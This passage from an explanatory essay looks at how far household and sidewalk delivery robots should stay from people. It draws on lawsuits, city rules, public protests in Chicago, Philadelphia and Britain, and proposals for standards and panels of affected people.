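*Separate gaps* give everyone the distance they asked for and still leave the robot more room than the strictest value. A filter can enforce them by using the smallest value of d − g over all three people, where d is the robot's distance from a person and g is that person's gap. But if the robot misidentifies Chloe as Ana, it may come a metre too close to her. If it corrects the error at 0.7 m, it is already 0.8 m inside the failure set. It should therefore keep 1.5 m from each person until it has confidently identified them. It would always keep 1.5 m from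 visitors.

Even perfect recognition does not help when Ana, sitting next to Chloe on the sofa, asks for her tea, because Ana can give up her own gap but not Chloe's. General-purpose models also did worst in LUDIUS in situations with several people. At home, Ana can easily solve the problem by getting up, or Chloe can by saying she doesn't mind.

### Strangers on a pavement

Pedestrians cannot meet to agree on how much space a robot should leave, and a robot cannot keep a personal gap for people it does not know. Breidinger's lawsuit and a similar one against Serve Robotics, both filed in October 2026, show what recognising people might involve. They allege that the robots scanned customers' faces and hands without the written notice and consent that Illinois law requires. A robot's operator could get signed consent from three housemates, but not from everyone the robot passes on the street.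 Both companies deny collecting biometric data, and Serve told CBS News, in *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*, that its systems are not designed to identify individuals.

The strictest value doesn't work well either. If a robot 0.5 m wide had to stay 1.35 m from pedestrians, it could pass one who is also 0.5 m wide only on a pavement at least 2.35 m wide. On narrower pavements, the limit would effectively ban the robot whenever people were around.

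Whether someone uses a wheelchair, cane or guide dog matters more than their personal taste, and a robot can recognise all three without knowing who the person is. The comparison with two people negotiating in a corridor assumes that both can move, but *Delivery robots on UK pavements*, a letter from the walking charity Living Streets (2026) to the transport secretary, describes cases in which one can't. A wheelchair user may have no dropped kerb nearby, and a guide dog's training may stop it from leading its owner into the road. If the robot keeps to the pavement as programmed, neither the person nor the robot can get past.

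### Who set the delivery robots' limits?

Governments have set broad limits and left most of the details to companies. Washington, DC, allows delivery robots that weigh up to 90 pounds (41 kg) empty and travel at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to the city transport department's page *Personal Delivery Devices*. Pennsylvania allows 550 pounds (250 kg) and 12 mph (19 km/h) on pavements, as Alter (2021) reported in *Robots Are Stealing Our Sidewalks*. At top speed, the heaviest robot allowed in Pennsylvania has almost nine times the kinetic energy of the heaviest allowed in Washington, although injuries differ much less between the two places than the rules do.

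Both also require robots to yield to pedestrians. DDOT's conditions do not set a distance or time for yielding, so a company's engineers have to decide. Serve's software was supposed to predict what pedestrians intended and let them go first. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that, after the collision with Mark Chaney in West Hollywood, the company found that the software had made the robot get in his way.

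Where cities do define times, these can be far too long for the person waiting. In Los Angeles, LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021) defines a robot as "dwelling" when it stands idle for up to an hour and "parking" when it does so for longer, but a wheelchair user at a blocked kerb ramp needs a limit measured in seconds.

The reporting rules have a similar gap. DDOT asks the public to report dangerous or illegal robots to the company that runs them, though people can also contact the department. Companies must tell DDOT about incidents that involve injury or property damage. They would not have to report a robot that blocked a ramp without hurting anybody, as happened in Pittsburgh, so the city might never hear of it.

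### How the public has tried to change them

Chicago's delivery robots operate under a pilot programme that ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts. By December 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed a petition to pause the programme and over 350 had submitted incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). By October 2026, the petition had over 4,600 signatures. One man said he needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot. Serve told the Chicago Tribune (2026) that he had walked away with no visible marks, although it later processed a claim for him.

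The city's politicians have heard different things from residents. Bill Conway, whose ward was used to test the robots, told Axios that residents had sent only a handful of questions. Daniel La Spata asked residents of another ward whether the robots should expand further into it. According to Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*, nearly 83 per cent of about 500 respondents strongly disagreed, and La Spata blocked the expansion but left Coco's existing area alone. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so 83 per cent probably overstates the opposition, but the result is still good evidence that many bystanders object.

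Other cities have used the same kind of power. Toronto banned small, remotely piloted delivery robots after disability advocates raised concerns, according to the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center. The council in Glendale, California, approved a one-year pilot with 30 robots for each of two companies, and the city can cancel the agreements at 30 days' notice, as Butcher reported in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*. These decisions settle where robots may go and how many are allowed, but they give residents no direct way to change how a robot behaves, for instance by making it wait beside the ramp instead of on it.

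Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor in Philadelphia, spent months protesting delivery robots by standing in front of them, usually for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. In October 2026 she refused to let one pass, and police cited her for disorderly conduct, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. She told CNN that until then she had believed her rights outranked the robot's. Pennsylvania law classes delivery robots as pedestrians but requires them to give way to people. The robot presumably did so, but the police then required Marvin to let it pass.

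Living Streets writes that robots operate in Sheffield, Leeds, Cambridge and elsewhere in Britain without any national framework. In Sheffield, Starship set up a robot hub at a scout hut without telling residents or the council's transport officers. The council's electoral manager discovered it by accident while checking the building, which is also a polling station.

The UK government plans to trial pavement robots and promises detailed public consultation before any permanent rules, according to a July 2026 parliamentary answer (*Delivery Services*, 2026). Living Streets fears that a consultation held while the robots are already running will mostly confirm the status quo. Its campaign page, *My pavements are not for sale*, reports that half of Britons would not allow the robots on pavements at all. The figure is the campaign's own, but it suggests that the public is divided over whether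 robots belong on pavements, which is a separate question from how far away they should stay.

Sidewalk robots benefit some bystanders. Serve argues that its robots replace cars, which are far more dangerous to pedestrians. According to Next City, Coco's robots report obstacles such as badly parked scooters to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. But a wheelchair user stuck behind a robot may get none of these benefits.

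### Who could decide?

*Manufacturers* can act fastest. They know how their robots brake, and they can change the software of a whole fleet at once, as Starship and Serve did or promised to do after their incidents. But a wider gap benefits pedestrians and slows the company's deliveries, so companies have a reason to choose small gaps unless complaints become expensive. Chaney asked Serve to set up an accessibility council, which would at least let the company hear objections before another video spreads online.

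In a home or on a ward, people could choose their own *settings within bounds*. A sensible rule would be that people can loosen the limits only around themselves. Ana could then let the robot come closer to her but not to Chloe, and a nurse in a hurry could not reduce the gap between the robot and a patient. The bounds would protect visitors and keep one cautious person from immobilising the robot. Settings are less helpful to people who can't use them, such as a patient with dementia, because somebody else has to choose for them. On a pavement they hardly help, because the only user is a customer who is absent for most of the journey.

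Standards bodies could make robots from different companies behave alike, so that pedestrians know what to expect. Most of their work so far concerns physical safety, but a working group called HRI4Humanoids has begun on social behaviour. Its survey for experts, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, covers distance, touch, gaze, pointing, gestures, sound and timing. A timing standard could limit how long a robot may stand in someone's way, and a sound standard would define what "be quiet around the bed" means.

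The survey is aimed particularly at people with expertise in human interaction, human-robot interaction or humanoids, and does not list experience of being stuck behind a robot. Preferences vary so much that the group would probably do better to standardise how to measure a gap than to choose one number worldwide. Each country or building could then set its own value, and a buyer could check whether a robot kept to it.

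*Regulators* can impose limits on a company that doesn't want them, and voters can remove the politicians in charge. Of the groups here, only regulators can give a bystander's objection legal force. But many lack the time and expertise to deal with details. In June 2026 a British minister said the transport department had no staff working solely on delivery robots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Delivery Services* (2026). Companies also lobby. Living Streets cites academic research that found Starship's early presence in California let it shape the state's permit rules around its own robots.

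*Panels of affected people* would include people whom the other methods tend to miss. The *Disabled Citizens' Inquiry* (2023) offers a model from street design in the UK. Disabled people described the barriers they faced, designed solutions and refined them with transport professionals. An independent survey then tested the solutions with a representative sample of disabled people across the country, which answers the usual objection that a small panel represents only its own members.

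A panel on robots could also produce numbers by having its members take a version of the Mainz button test, signalling when a robot came too close or waited too long. Testing would take longer than using a manufacturer's guess, and would need repeating as people got used to robots.

Panels will not always agree, because access needs can conflict. *Policy Must Be Truly Inclusive for a Fairer World* (Pickering, 2026) describes work on such conflicts in the London borough of Lambeth, which has an accessibility working group. A robot that beeps constantly would be easier for blind pedestrians to locate but could be unbearable for some autistic people. A panel could discover this before a fleet arrived and look for a compromise, such as a sound that starts only when somebody is near. The company could still ignore the panel's advice unless its permit required it to comply.
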